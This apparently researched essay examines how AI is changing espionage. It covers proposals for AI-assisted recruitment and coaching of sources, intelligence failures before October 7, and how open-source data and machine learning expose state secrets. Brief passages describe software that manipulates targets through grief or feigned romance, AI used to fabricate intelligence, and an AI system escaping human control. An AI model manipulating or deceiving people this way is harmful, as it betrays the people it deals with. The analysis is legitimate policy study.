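SCSP holds that persuading someone to betray their country takes trust that an algorithm cannot build, but it also expects software to build rapport and trust through convincing personas. Its proposal addresses this tension by leaving the decisive stages to a human. By then, though, ALMOND would have formed the early bond with a machine. SCSP concedes that a source who discovered this might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

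It also raises the question of who is accountable for a mistake. If a source recruited by software passes on fabricated intelligence or is executed, the programmer, the supervising officer and the agency's director could each blame someone else. Software might identify a target's bereavement as the most efficient way to manipulate them, or pretend to be in love with them. SCSP would require an accountable person to make the final decision to recruit, to assign a source's tasks and to approve any action that puts the source at serious risk. American law is also unclear on some of the preparatory work, including whether querying a commercial model that can reproduce Americans' personal information counts as intelligence collection.

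A different version is Aaron Brown's "Case Officer in a Box", a small offline device that could question a source in any language. It might ask an Iranian scientist to point on a map to the building that houses a laboratory. Brown accepts that a human would still have to recruit the source. Cooper Wimmer, a former CIA officer known for recruiting sources, doubts that a source would trust the device, and told Ignatius, "No one is going to put their life in the hands of a bot." The source might reasonably suspect a trap set by their own government. Brown has a commercial interest in the idea because his company, Lumbra, builds AI agents for intelligence work.

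### Screening, checking and coaching

Mulligan proposes three more modest uses of AI. The first is to screen volunteers who walk into an embassy and offer secrets. Some of the most valuable sources in history began this way, but most volunteers are disturbed, dishonest or sent by another service to identify the embassy's intelligence officers. Today someone has to meet them to find out. Mulligan suggests that an AI system handle the first conversation, so that staff with no intelligence role can turn away the obviously unsuitable volunteers. This would protect officers' cover, but it could also turn away a frightened or incoherent person with valuable information without anyone realising the mistake.

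The second use Mulligan describes is checking sources who are already working. Generative AI makes lying easier, because a source can give a model past reports and the names of colleagues and get back a plausible new report. Forging a document or video usually used to require the backing of an intelligence service. Mulligan cites a system that used facial movements, gaze and head position to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field.

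The size of the drop in accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 sources are fabricating. A system that is right about both groups 98 percent of the time would flag 49 fabricators and 19 honest sources. At 80 percent, it would flag 40 fabricators and 190 honest sources, and a service that acted on those flags would damage its relationships with far more honest sources than dishonest ones. Such a tool could help an officer decide whom to check again, but it could not settle whether a source is lying.

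Mulligan also proposes using small drones to confirm that sources work where they claim and meet the people they describe. This is cheaper and safer than sending a surveillance team into a hostile country, but a drone over a source's house could draw the local security service's attention to the source.

The third use is coaching officers. Before a meeting, an officer would give a secure language model the source's social media posts, earlier reports and the political background. The model would suggest what to say, which topics to avoid, what objections to expect and what to wear. An earpiece or smart glasses could relay advice during the conversation. AI models already rival people at persuasion in some narrow settings, such as written debates, but persuading a source under stress in person is much harder.

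Persuasion of this kind could backfire. Mulligan notes that the more a message depends on persuasive skill, the less a listener should let it change their mind, because they cannot tell whether it convinces them because it is true or because it is skilful. He applies this to messages that are not delivered in person, but a source who knew that software was coaching the officer might reasonably have the same doubt in face-to-face meetings.

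### What the CIA reports using

In its public statements in 2026, the CIA has described AI mainly as a tool for analysts. In April, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the planned AI "coworkers" will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

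Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, while SCSP, which hosted the event where Ellis spoke, calls it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The CIA has not published the report, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it a person wrote or checked.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the CIA had already put generative AI tools on its top-secret systems. It also reported that Lakshmi Raman, the agency's AI chief, expected AI agents to become heavily involved in espionage, with a person still in the process.

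In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, a June speech, CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year. It had also reorganized its digital directorate around cybersecurity, data and infrastructure, and elevated its cyber intelligence center to a mission center. Ratcliffe wants more officers to be as comfortable with code as with human sources, but insists that people will still choose the direction.

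The speech contains nothing about software recruiting or handling a source. The nearest official statement came in July 2025, when a CIA spokesperson told Ignatius that the agency was exploiting many of the same technologies "to recruit spies and steal information." This could mean using AI to find promising people and study their habits, or much more. If American officials are right about the consulting sites, the best-documented uses of AI in recruitment are Chinese, and they are limited to generated photographs.

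The CIA is changing its targets as well as its tools. MeriTalk reports that Ellis called in September 2026 for a more technology-focused workforce and different intelligence targets to compete with China. Mulligan says such a workforce matters partly because a case officer who hears about a new chipmaking technique will not report it without knowing that it is important. He recommends basic AI training for every case officer, and suggests that some AI researchers may respond better to a promise that the United States will develop AI safely than to appeals about competing with China.

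### Tradecraft reform at the CIA and FBI

The CIA began reorganizing well before these speeches. An internal group on cameras expanded to cover UTS as officers realized that payment systems, apps and Wi-Fi also left permanent records. In 2018 the operations directorate appointed Chafetz its first chief of tradecraft. He told Ignatius that an instructor objected to his reforms, saying new officers still had to learn "the basics". Some of those basics, such as taking long routes to expose followers, could create a suspicious record.

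Duyane Norman, another senior officer, had persuaded his superiors to let him use an overseas post as a "station of the future", where officers could test new technology and drop outdated practices. Norman says the experiment had some successes against surveillance. But it was still a CIA station, which is usually inside an embassy, the first place a rival service looks for case officers.

The FBI's reforms are better documented, because auditors examined them. In December 2022 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General told the bureau that its response to UTS was disjointed and inconsistent. The following month Director Christopher Wray made UTS a "Tier 1" risk for the whole organization. Senior officials from across the bureau formed a Red Team to find weaknesses in every division and plan fixes.

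When the auditors asked for the group's analysis of those weaknesses, they received a single page that covered three of the six categories the group had set itself, without details or explanation. The FBI later said the page was only an outline. Its Counterintelligence Division had already produced a much more thorough study, *Anatomy of a Case*, which traced how surveillance data could expose a typical investigation. The office leading the Red Team had not heard of the study until the auditors asked, and the group then decided to look at broader gaps.

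The auditors also found that nobody had clear authority to make the rest of the bureau change. One unit had tradecraft expertise but could not make anyone follow its advice, and a plan to turn it into a full Office of Tradecraft had stalled. Every employee had to take a 45-minute awareness course every two years, but the advanced courses were optional and had few places. A later data breach, most details of which the government has redacted, showed that the FBI also lacked a clear chain of command for responding to such incidents.

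The Inspector General recommended that the FBI account for every known weakness in the plan, coordinate the scattered efforts, settle who is in charge when something goes wrong, and expand advanced training. The FBI neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations but promised corrective action. Most of the audit covers the period up to January 2024, so the bureau may have fixed some of these problems since.

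### Are services only building "faster horses"?

Norman accuses the CIA of trying to build "faster horses", a reference to the saying that Henry Ford's customers would have asked for those instead of cars. Station HYPO's republished column largely agrees and concludes that the agency needs an entirely new set of tools.

The FBI's one-page analysis and the instructor's objection to Chafetz both support part of the charge. Much of the CIA's published program also speeds up existing work by helping analysts draft and officials buy software sooner. The figure of nearly 400 purchases in six months measures speed and does not show that any source is safer.

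The critics' evidence also has limits. Norman and Chafetz retired in 2019 and Brown left in 2021, before the current generation of AI. Several of the people Ignatius interviewed now sell the technology they say the agency needs. Old methods can also suit new problems, as a dead drop may if nobody can trust a video call. A better test of adaptation is whether a service has reconsidered the whole operation, including the embassy, the officer's travel and the meeting.

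By that test, the clearest breaks with the past are the fake consulting firms and Russia's hired amateurs, which let an operation begin without an officer in the target country. Both methods depend on treating recruits as expendable. A job applicant may not know who is paying, and an arsonist can go to prison for 17 years while his handler stays out of reach. SCSP's ethical rules would require services to make sure that sources understand the risks before accepting them. A service that follows those rules has to spend time with each source, so it cannot copy the cheapest new methods.

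## The value of human sources

Handling a source carefully takes years, and a source who is caught may be killed. Former officers disagree about whether human sources will still be worth the time and risk once AI can search nearly everything else.

### Two forecasts

David Ignatius predicted that "human spies in the field will become rare" in the column that Station HYPO republished. He expects the CIA to risk the lives of an officer and a source only occasionally, for information it cannot do without. His forecast draws on what former officers told him. When Duyane Norman retired in 2019, he warned the CIA's director that she was in the position of the head of Kodak, the film company that digital cameras overtook. Aaron Brown told Ignatius that nobody had said intelligence must come only from humans. He reasoned that when a leader makes a decision, somebody has to act on it, and that action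 shows up in data that software can gather. Ignatius does not quote either man as making the same forecast.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan argues that AI will make intelligence from human sources more important. Mulligan assumes that AI will not exterminate or subjugate humanity, and that people will still have access to some information worth stealing. The article is about what intelligence services should do, so it is not evidence that any service already values its sources more.

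The two forecasts are more compatible than they seem. Ignatius predicts how many spies there will be, while Mulligan predicts how much an additional one would be worth, and spies could become both rarer and more valuable. Mulligan accepts that there may be fewer sources and that intelligence from AI may be better overall. The remaining dispute is whether the value of another source will rise faster than the cost of running one.

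SCSP considers classic espionage methods nearly impossible to use safely in some places, but argues that only human sources can reliably reveal what an adversary intends.

### Cheap data and scarce secrets

Mulligan's main argument is about marginal value, the benefit of one more unit of something. He starts from the premise that AI makes technical collection cheap. Once, only governments had strong encryption and satellite photography. Now anyone can download strong encryption software for free and hire a commercial satellite that shows details about 30 centimeters across.

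He adds that a capability gives little advantage once every rival has it, and that no sensor can collect some kinds of information. His examples are data on computers with no outside connection, foreign leaders' intentions, and "off-switches" for dangerous AI systems, which their designers would hide from the AI. Recruiting people who know such things remains difficult, so rivals cannot easily catch up. A shorter version of the argument in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes Ignatius's forecast and responds with these points.

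Mulligan draws an analogy to horse racing, where gamblers bet against one another. In the 1980s, gamblers who used statistical models made enormous profits at the expense of those who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has the models and the odds reflect them, so the remaining edge comes increasingly from human judgment.

The analogy fits espionage only in part, because one gambler's gain is another's loss, while a government warned of an invasion benefits even if five others have the same satellite picture. Cheap data can also replace sources. A clerk who counted tanks in a depot is worth little when a satellite can count them. CSIS judges that true secrets have become far rarer and that the calculation about whether to steal them has changed. The marginal argument is strongest for the few people who know things no sensor can record.

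It also leaves out the cost. Mulligan expects surveillance to get much worse and cover to matter more, but he does not estimate how many more sources a service would lose. Suppose that a source reports until capture, and that the chance of capture is the same every year. Then:

average years of reporting per source lost = 1 / annual chance of capture

If a service loses 5 percent of its sources a year, it gets 20 years of reporting for each source lost. If it loses 20 percent, it gets five years, so each year's reporting would have to be worth four times as much to provide the same value per source lost. These rates are hypothetical because no service publishes the real ones.

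Actual losses of sources also come in clusters, as they did for the CIA in China. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Enduring Value of HUMINT in Countering Russia and China*, the agency had to rebuild there from nearly nothing while Xi Jinping was consolidating power. The article treats the resulting ignorance as proof that human sources are indispensable, but the episode also shows the damage that relying on them can cause.

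### Ten fake calls for every real one

Mulligan's second reason is that people may be able to tell real information from machine-made noise. He imagines a state that uses AI to invent ten phone calls for every real call worth intercepting, all of them convincing and containing carefully chosen falsehoods. If officials made 100 real calls a day, a rival would intercept 1,100. A call picked at random would have a 9 percent chance of being real, and relying on the intercepts could be worse than having none.

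A human source could help interceptors who have the words of a call but don't know whether anyone spoke them. A minister's secretary might know that the call took place, even without knowing what was said.

The help is much more useful if the source knows which calls are real rather than guesses. Suppose the secretary recognizes 90 of the 100 real calls but also vouches for 100 of the 1,000 fakes. Analysts would then trust more fake calls than real ones. A secretary who could confirm only five calls, all listed in the minister's diary, would be more useful, because analysts could study those five to learn how the fakes differ.

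Analysts could detect some fakes without a human source. If an invented call orders a brigade to move and the brigade stays put, satellite images will show that it hasn't moved. The state would have to keep a thousand false calls a day consistent with its troop movements, its payments and one another. Calls about decisions that nobody has yet carried out would be the hardest to check this way, and the secretary might be the only means of testing them.

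Mulligan's example is a thought experiment, and he does not name a state that has tried it. He also suggests that a service overwhelmed by electronic material could fall back on human reports because their volume would be manageable, though having fewer reports does not make them more likely to be true.

### Fabricated reports

AI also helps sources lie. Some invent reports because they have lost their access, want more money or fear that the service will drop them, and others work for the opposing side. Mulligan adds that a source could run a model at home and train it on the case officer's usual questions. Someone who never had any secrets, such as a ministry employee with a promising job title, could do much the same and sell invented intelligence for years. Before AI, few people had the imagination and discipline to keep up such a story under questioning.

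Mulligan grants all this but expects fabrication by human sources to be manageable, whereas fakes could overwhelm electronic collection. A case officer can question a source repeatedly and keep a record of which reports proved true. That should work against a lone fabricator, since an AI model can make a report plausible but cannot supply facts it has no information on. This checking works less well for reports about intentions. If a source says a general nearly ordered an attack last month, nothing may ever happen to confirm or refute it.

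Software has so far offered little help in assessing human sources. *HUMINT* (2026), a review of technology for human intelligence, finds that machine lie detection and automated emotion recognition have not been adequately shown to work outside the settings where researchers developed them. It finds better support for patient, noncoercive interviewing, which tends to produce more information that an officer can check.

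A rival service could exploit the practice of checking human sources and intercepts against each other. If it had turned a minister's secretary who was spying for another service, it could have the secretary vouch for phone calls it had faked. The other service would then trust the fakes more than if it had no source at all.

### Trust in person

Mulligan's third reason is that dead drops and brief meetings become more valuable as deepfakes and attacks on encryption make electronic messages harder to trust. These methods would still work if an AI system escaped human control and compromised phones and email.

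This argument is about how to communicate with sources, and someone could accept it and still want fewer of them. It also overlooks a simpler remedy for deepfakes. An officer can give a source a secret digital key at one meeting, and the source can use it to sign later messages with a signature that a fake voice cannot forge. The key fails if a security service seizes it or forces the source to use it, but dead drops have the same weakness, since a service that has caught a source can leave its own material there.

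### Sources at the top

The strongest cases for human sources involve people close to a leader or a weapons program. When American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel secretly working for the CIA and MI6, had already supplied detailed information about such missiles. The Cipher Brief credits him with enabling analysts to identify them. The photographs showed where the missiles were, and his material helped explain what they could do. The Soviet Union executed him in 1963.

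The Cipher Brief's other main case concerns intentions. According to American press reports, a longtime CIA source in the Kremlin provided evidence that Vladimir Putin personally oversaw interference in the 2016 US election. Some American intelligence officials still dispute that conclusion. The CIA brought the source out of Russia in 2017 for safety, and the loss reportedly left the agency "effectively blinded" about Putin's inner circle.

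Successes like these reach the public through leaks, memoirs and old files, and advocates of human spying cite the best ones. Nobody outside the intelligence services can count the sources who took the same risks and supplied nothing important.

### Traces of a decision

Five years after that reported loss, the United States warned correctly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted Washington could listen to Putin himself and thought it had relied partly on intercepted messages between other Russian officials and officers. Putin's orders had to spread to more and more people, and the troops gathering at the border were easy to watch.

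The case supports Brown, though the public record does not rule out a human source. An invasion on that scale takes a vast number of people to prepare, but a decision to poison one man or call off an attack involves far fewer and may leave no trace until it is too late to be useful. The people who see the traces also have to believe them. CSIS notes that many Europeans kept falsely hoping that Russia would leave Ukraine alone until Washington made its intelligence public.

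### October 7, 2023

There were also advance signs of Hamas's attack on Israel, which killed nearly 1,200 people. Israeli soldiers on the Gaza border reported near-daily drills, including mock attacks on replicas of Israeli communities and of a tank, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote that the training was "preparation for the real thing," but a senior officer thought the scenario was imaginary.

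The drills matched a 40-page Hamas plan that Israel had obtained. The plan called for an attack on a Sabbath or Jewish holiday, starting with drones disabling the border cameras. Senior officials believed that Hamas could not carry it out and would not give up the economic benefits of calm. Versions of the plan reached the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, in 2018 and 2022. The agency's own inquiry, which Israel Hayom (2025) summarizes, found that the Shin Bet had never adopted the plan as a scenario to prepare for or to check new warning signs against.

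The last signs before the October 7 attack were ambiguous. By October 5, Hamas had activated about 45 communication devices, compared with 38 during the 2022 holidays and 37 during Ramadan in 2023. Hamas had not attacked on either earlier occasion, although Israel later learned that it had considered doing so both times. Israel therefore could not tell from the number of devices that Hamas had decided to attack this time. The Shin Bet warned the army and police at 3:03 a.m. on October 7 that an offensive was possible, but could not say how large it would be or when it would come.

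One human source warned the Shin Bet that Hamas was planning something big for the week after Yom Kippur. Hamas attacked a few days after that week ended. Ynetnews' *Shin Bet had warning of Hamas plan months before massacre, report* dates the tip to two months before the attack. The officers who received it did not pass it to their superiors, reasoning that if it were accurate, other signs would appear. Hanauer and Connell write that the agency considered the source credible, but Ynetnews reports that it rated the source highly credible only later.

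Another source may have helped Hamas. According to Israeli media reports relayed by The Jewish Chronicle, a man told his Shin Bet handler on October 6 that Hamas was not deploying for an attack. Israeli forces later arrested him on suspicion of working for Hamas, and one broadcaster reported that he had confessed. *Hamas claims double agents deceived Shin Bet before Oct. 7 attack* (Kleiman, 2025) reports a Hamas official's claim that the group used several such people to create a false impression of calm, though Hamas has an obvious interest in boasting about this.

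Israel had few good sources in Gaza. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) attributes this partly to a botched operation that Hamas uncovered there in 2018. According to Israel National News' *Shin Bet chief Ronen Bar*, Shin Bet later recruited many new sources but struggled to make full use of them without access to the territory.

Technical collection had gaps too. In 2021 Unit 8200 stopped covering Gaza overnight and on weekends, and Hamas's October 2023 attack came early on a Saturday. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which the attackers used. CSIS's judgment that only interpretation failed is therefore too generous, although Israel had collected enough to justify a much stronger defense.

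Both sides of the argument can use this history. Consistent with Mulligan's marginal argument, a second source with the same warning might have given the Shin Bet officers the confirmation they were waiting for. But the army's reports of the drills already provided confirmation. Software that compared the tip, the drills and the plan might have connected them, though officers who dismissed their own analysts could have dismissed the software too.

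Roni Numa, the reserve general in charge of an official investigation into the failures that led to the October 7 attack, blames reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Most of the published findings come from the agencies that failed. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, Helm reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026).

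### How many people know

*Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack* (The Irish Times, 2023) quotes a Reuters interview in which a source close to Hamas described those who planned the attack as "a very tight circle." Israeli officials believe that even Hamas's political leaders abroad did not know the details. When only a handful of people know a secret, each of them is very valuable to a spy service, but the service has few people to approach.

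AI could shrink such circles further if leaders give planning and paperwork to software, because fewer aides and clerks would know their plans. Mulligan concedes that, other things being equal, this would lower the overall value of human intelligence, and he treats it as a limit on the futures his argument covers. A plan that exists mainly on a computer system is a natural target for hackers. But SCSP points out that an insider is often the only way into a network with no outside connection, so the engineers who maintain such a system could become the sources a service most wants.

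### Evidence that would favor each side

Court records are the best public clue to how risky human spying is. If trials in China, Russia and Iran showed that security services were catching sources within months when they once took years, Ignatius's forecast would look right. The records would still omit sources who are never caught, and governments can hold such trials in secret.

Mulligan's fake-call argument would gain support if a state flooded its own networks with invented traffic and rivals needed an insider's help to make sense of it. An insider's accurate report of an attack that left almost no data behind would also support Mulligan. The fake-call argument would be weaker if intelligence services kept giving accurate warnings from intercepts and satellites alone. Evidence that AI had repeatedly predicted leaders' decisions before any orders went out would go further and undermine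 the claim that learning leaders' intentions requires a human source.

The CIA's recruitment videos for Chinese officers are not conclusive evidence that human sources have become more valuable, because a service might also advertise for sources when it has lost too many.

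## What states can still keep secret

The case for risking a human source depends on which secrets governments can still protect from open-source intelligence. That depends largely on how much of a secret outsiders can observe. An air base needs runways, fuel deliveries and people who carry phones, but a leader can decide to use the base without leaving any record.

| Secret | What gives it away | What is hardest to learn from outside |
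|---|---|---|
| Sites and forces | Satellite pictures, phone locations, ship and aircraft signals | What is inside a building, tunnel or silo |
| Technical designs | Research papers, patents, purchases, job histories | Exact dimensions, materials and software |
| Plans | Exercises, movements of troops and supplies | The date, and whether the preparations are a bluff |
| Intentions | Past behavior, and orders once someone gives them | Whatever a leader has told nobody |

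MizarVision, a Chinese company that applies AI to satellite pictures and to ship and aircraft signals, claims that it tracked the US buildup months before the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But analysts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) say the operation caught Beijing off guard. If both accounts are right, China could see the forces without learning of the decision to use them.

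### Deep and shallow secrets

A government can also hide the fact that it has a secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something but not what it is, and deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals that it is concealing anything. For example, an agency's unreleased photographs of guards abusing detainees are a shallow secret if the public knows they exist, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency suspects it. Most secrets lie between these extremes, depending on how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

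Pozen built on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who observed in 1988 that people can decide whether to search for a shallow secret but cannot search for a secret they don't suspect exists. Unredacted (2010), a blog on government records, makes the same point about freedom-of-information requests, which are much easier to write when the requester knows about the documents. Intelligence services face a similar problem when they decide where to point satellites and whom to recruit.

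Deep secrets therefore depend partly on nobody asking the right question. Software that sorts through everything and reports whatever looks odd weakens that protection. It often makes a deep secret shallow by revealing that it exists but not what it contains, and a shallow secret can last for a long time. Russia can assume that the CIA has sources in Moscow, for example, without knowing who they are.

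### The half-life of secrets

American agencies must declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies, so the system is designed for secrets that last for decades. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, the legal scholar Peter Swire asks what happens if important secrets often come out within months or a few years.

Swire gives three reasons to expect this. First, cheap computing lets outsiders find patterns and publish them without a newspaper's help, and amateur astronomers already track spy satellites. Second, the people who keep the secrets have changed, since agencies rely on contractors who move between jobs and sometimes list the names of classified programs on LinkedIn. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence community regarded Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, as a whistleblower, but a leader at one Silicon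 Valley company thought more than 90 percent of its employees would. Third, agencies now break into the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use, which gives insiders more reason to leak and system owners more chances to notice the break-ins.

Taken literally, a half-life gives a simple formula:

chance that a secret survives t years = 0.5^(t / half-life)

A secret has a 76 percent chance of lasting ten years if its half-life is 25 years, and a 25 percent chance if its half-life is five years. These figures are only illustrations. Swire offers no measured half-life, and nobody can count the secrets that remain hidden. Secrets also do not decay independently as atoms do, because one leak can expose thousands at once.

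Swire advises officials to apply a "front-page test" before an operation by asking how it would look in a newspaper. The test helps when embarrassment is the only harm exposure could cause, but it does little to protect a weapon design, which loses its value once published, even if the public understands the reasons for it.

### The mosaic argument

Harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. Intelligence analysts have always combined facts this way, and Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, regards the idea as uncontroversial when it simply describes the world. It becomes disputed when a government uses it as a reason to withhold information. An agency can refuse to release an innocuous document on the ground that an enemy might already hold the other facts needed to work out a secret.

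American officials were making this argument by 1982, when FBI Director William Webster published an article about a test called Operation Mosaic. According to a court opinion by Judge Williams, the article examined seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. In a 2005 article, Pozen studied how the argument was later used (abstract reproduced in Resource Connection, 2005). He found the theory essentially valid but concluded that agencies had applied it in ways that were impossible to disprove and open to abuse. He urged judges to examine such claims more closely.

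The number of possible combinations helps explain why both sides have a point. A collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. No censor can check them all, so a dangerous combination may well be released, and an agency can always suggest that one might exist.

AI makes it practical to search far more of these combinations, which strengthens the agencies' warning. Agencies could also use AI to test that warning. An agency could give an AI system everything already public, ask it to work out the secret, then repeat the test with the disputed document added. If the document made no difference, the case for withholding it would be weaker, though a rival who also had stolen files might still work out the secret when the AI system could not.

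### Phones and fitness apps

In 2016, Mike Yeagley discovered the secret American headquarters in Syria by noticing that phones at a cement plant there had also been near Fort Bragg, though neither location revealed much on its own. According to a column republished by Station HYPO, Yeagley had been looking for data that might help refugees, and he bought the Syrian records cheaply because advertisers had little use for them. He checked for Fort Bragg phones on a whim. Commanders assumed that he had hacked or intercepted the data. David Ignatius, who visited the base several times as an embedded journalist, could not walk more than 50 yards there without an escort.

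Similar data remained for sale for years. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) reports that Wired and two German news outlets used billions of coordinates from a data broker to track people at or around 11 American military and intelligence sites in Germany.

Fitness apps reveal even more, because they record a route, a time and often a name. In November 2017 Strava published a world map of its users' exercise, and in January 2018 analysts noticed that it revealed military bases. Shephard Media's *Exercise tracking map highlights deployed troops’ location* describes how paths stood out in Iraq and Syria, including apparent routes between bases that could help someone plan an ambush. The map also exposed a previously unknown American base in Niger (Slayton, 2026, *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*). The Pentagon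 responded by restricting location features on devices. As recently as March 2026, a French sailor's runs gave away the position of the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*.

In August 2026 Sky News reported that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites across the Middle East and nearby countries. Iran later attacked many of these sites in the war that began on February 28. Most users gave their real names, and some routes showed bases that public maps omit, according to 凤凰网's *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026). One American contractor regularly ran around the naval base in Bahrain, stopped for two days, then resumed workouts at a local hotel, which Iran bombed six days later.

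The timing suggests that Iran used the app but does not prove it. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, confirmed in April that it had received several threat reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its people, but gave no details. The Financial Times notes that Iranian forces could also have learned about hotels from human spotters, online reviews and Facebook posts. L'Orient Today reports that no specific case directly links Iran's targeting to phone tracking, and that an American official denied that tracking had played a major role.

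Online maps, as well as troops, can expose details of military bases. In November 2026 Bellingcat found dozens of labels on Google Maps and similar services marking headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points at American bases in the Middle East. Some of the photographs that helped Bellingcat work out what the buildings were for came from the US military itself. *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (Crowe, 2026) concludes that blurring a picture is not enough if the map beside it is labeled.

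### China's missile silos

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, reported that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen, in the country's northwest. Eveleth had found them in commercial satellite images. The sites were almost identical to one another and resembled known launch facilities, including the domes that hid the digging.

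A few weeks later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, to the west. Builders had put up domes at only 14 silo sites and cleared the ground for another 19. The sites lay about three kilometers apart in a nearly perfect grid, so the researchers estimated that the finished field would hold about 110 silos. Analysts soon identified a third field in Inner Mongolia.

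The domes hid the holes, but rows of identical domes in an empty desert made the silo fields easy to recognize. China had turned a deep secret into a shallow one, because outsiders now knew that the silos existed and roughly how many there were. The pictures could not show how many silos would receive missiles, which also limits their use in checking arms agreements.

People did this work by eye. Image-recognition software handles repeated shapes on plain backgrounds well, so a state building a similar field today should expect outsiders to find it sooner.

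### Photographs and satellite images

AI can also work out where someone took a photograph. PIGEON, a program published by Stanford University researchers in 2023, placed more than 40 percent of its guesses on Google Street View scenes within 25 kilometers of the right spot. It won all six of its matches against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from pictures. In 2025 Bellingcat tested general-purpose chatbots on its researchers' unpublished travel photographs, and some of OpenAI's models did better than Google's image search. Current models are probably better than both.

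Although an error of 25 kilometers is far too large for aiming a missile, an analyst can still use the estimate to choose which satellite pictures to compare with the photograph, and may then identify the exact building from a roofline or a road. In July 2026, the commander of American forces in the Middle East warned that Iran was using troops' photographs and phone footage to judge its strikes and help pick targets.

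MizarVision is the best-known example of AI applied to satellite images. As the United States prepared to attack Iran in early 2026, posts credited to the company counted aircraft by type at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar and tracked two carrier groups. A person familiar with its platform told reporters that it uses AI on publicly available Western images and has no live access to American satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute believes that it also buys a lot of imagery from China's own Jilin satellites.

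MizarVision's posts are advertisements, so they leave out its mistakes. Another Chinese firm, Jing'an Technology, published what it claimed was a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. American officials doubt that such firms can break into stealth aircraft's communications. Counting parked aircraft is much easier, and nothing in the reporting suggests that MizarVision's counts were wrong.

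### Predicting what officials classified

Software can also guess which documents a government considers sensitive. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s, which officials had marked unclassified, limited official use, confidential or secret. The researchers trained seven standard machine-learning programs, which voted on each cable, and tested them on cables held back from training. The programs used only information available before the cable was sent, including its words, sender, recipient and subject codes.

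| Task | Share of sensitive cables found | Share of flagged cables that were sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate unclassified cables from all others | 90% | 89% |
| Separate unclassified cables from confidential and secret ones, leaving out "limited official use" | 92% | 93% |
| Separate secret cables from all others | 62% | 80% |

The "<11% false positives" in the abstract means that 11 percent of the flagged cables were in fact unclassified. These wrongly flagged cables made up 19 percent of all unclassified cables. Accuracy was highest on the last task, at almost 97 percent, but only about 6 percent of the cables were secret, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 94 percent.

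The system flagged hundreds of cables that the database had wrongly listed as unclassified, including a confidential report on Japan's sensitivity about American inspection of its nuclear facilities. It had trouble with secrets that depended on context. For example, Souza and colleagues reproduce a secret cable that only arranges a hotel stay in Cairo for two visitors.

Deleting records can also leave a pattern. The text of some cables was missing from the database, although their dates, senders and classifications survived. Secret cables were more than three times as likely to be missing their text as the least sensitive ones. Most of the gaps fall in 1975 and 1976, and they end with Henry Kissinger's departure as secretary of state. One covers the first half of December 1975, when Kissinger and President Ford met Indonesia's President Suharto and Ford approved the planned conquest of East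 Timor. The National Archives reports that the department deleted some cables on purpose but lost other data when it changed computer systems. Historians can use the pattern to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove a motive.

To help with the public release of records, the researchers propose software that suggests a classification for each new message and picks out old records that need close human review. Such help is needed, as the State Department once estimated it would take 75 years to review 450,000 pages of email from three of Hillary Clinton's aides. But software trained on past decisions also learns officials' habit of classifying too much.

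The study does not cover theft, but a thief could use the same method on a stolen archive. Suppose hackers take a million messages from an unclassified network, and 10,000 of them contain something sensitive. At the error rates in the first row of the table, the software would flag 9,000 of those along with about 188,000 harmless messages. The thieves would have a fifth as much to read, but fewer than one in 20 flagged messages would be sensitive. The programs in the study mostly counted words. A current language model can read for meaning and could go through all the messages, so burying sensitive messages among many dull ones no longer offers much protection.

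### Closing databases and restricting images

Governments have begun to restrict information that was previously available. China restricted foreign subscribers' access to parts of CNKI, its main academic database, in 2023, after American researchers had used Chinese records to study China's military. Russia made trading in leaked personal data a crime in late 2024. American commanders in the Middle East imposed their strictest limits on location services on the day the war with Iran began, and later considered collecting some troops' phones. These measures do not remove copies that people have already made.

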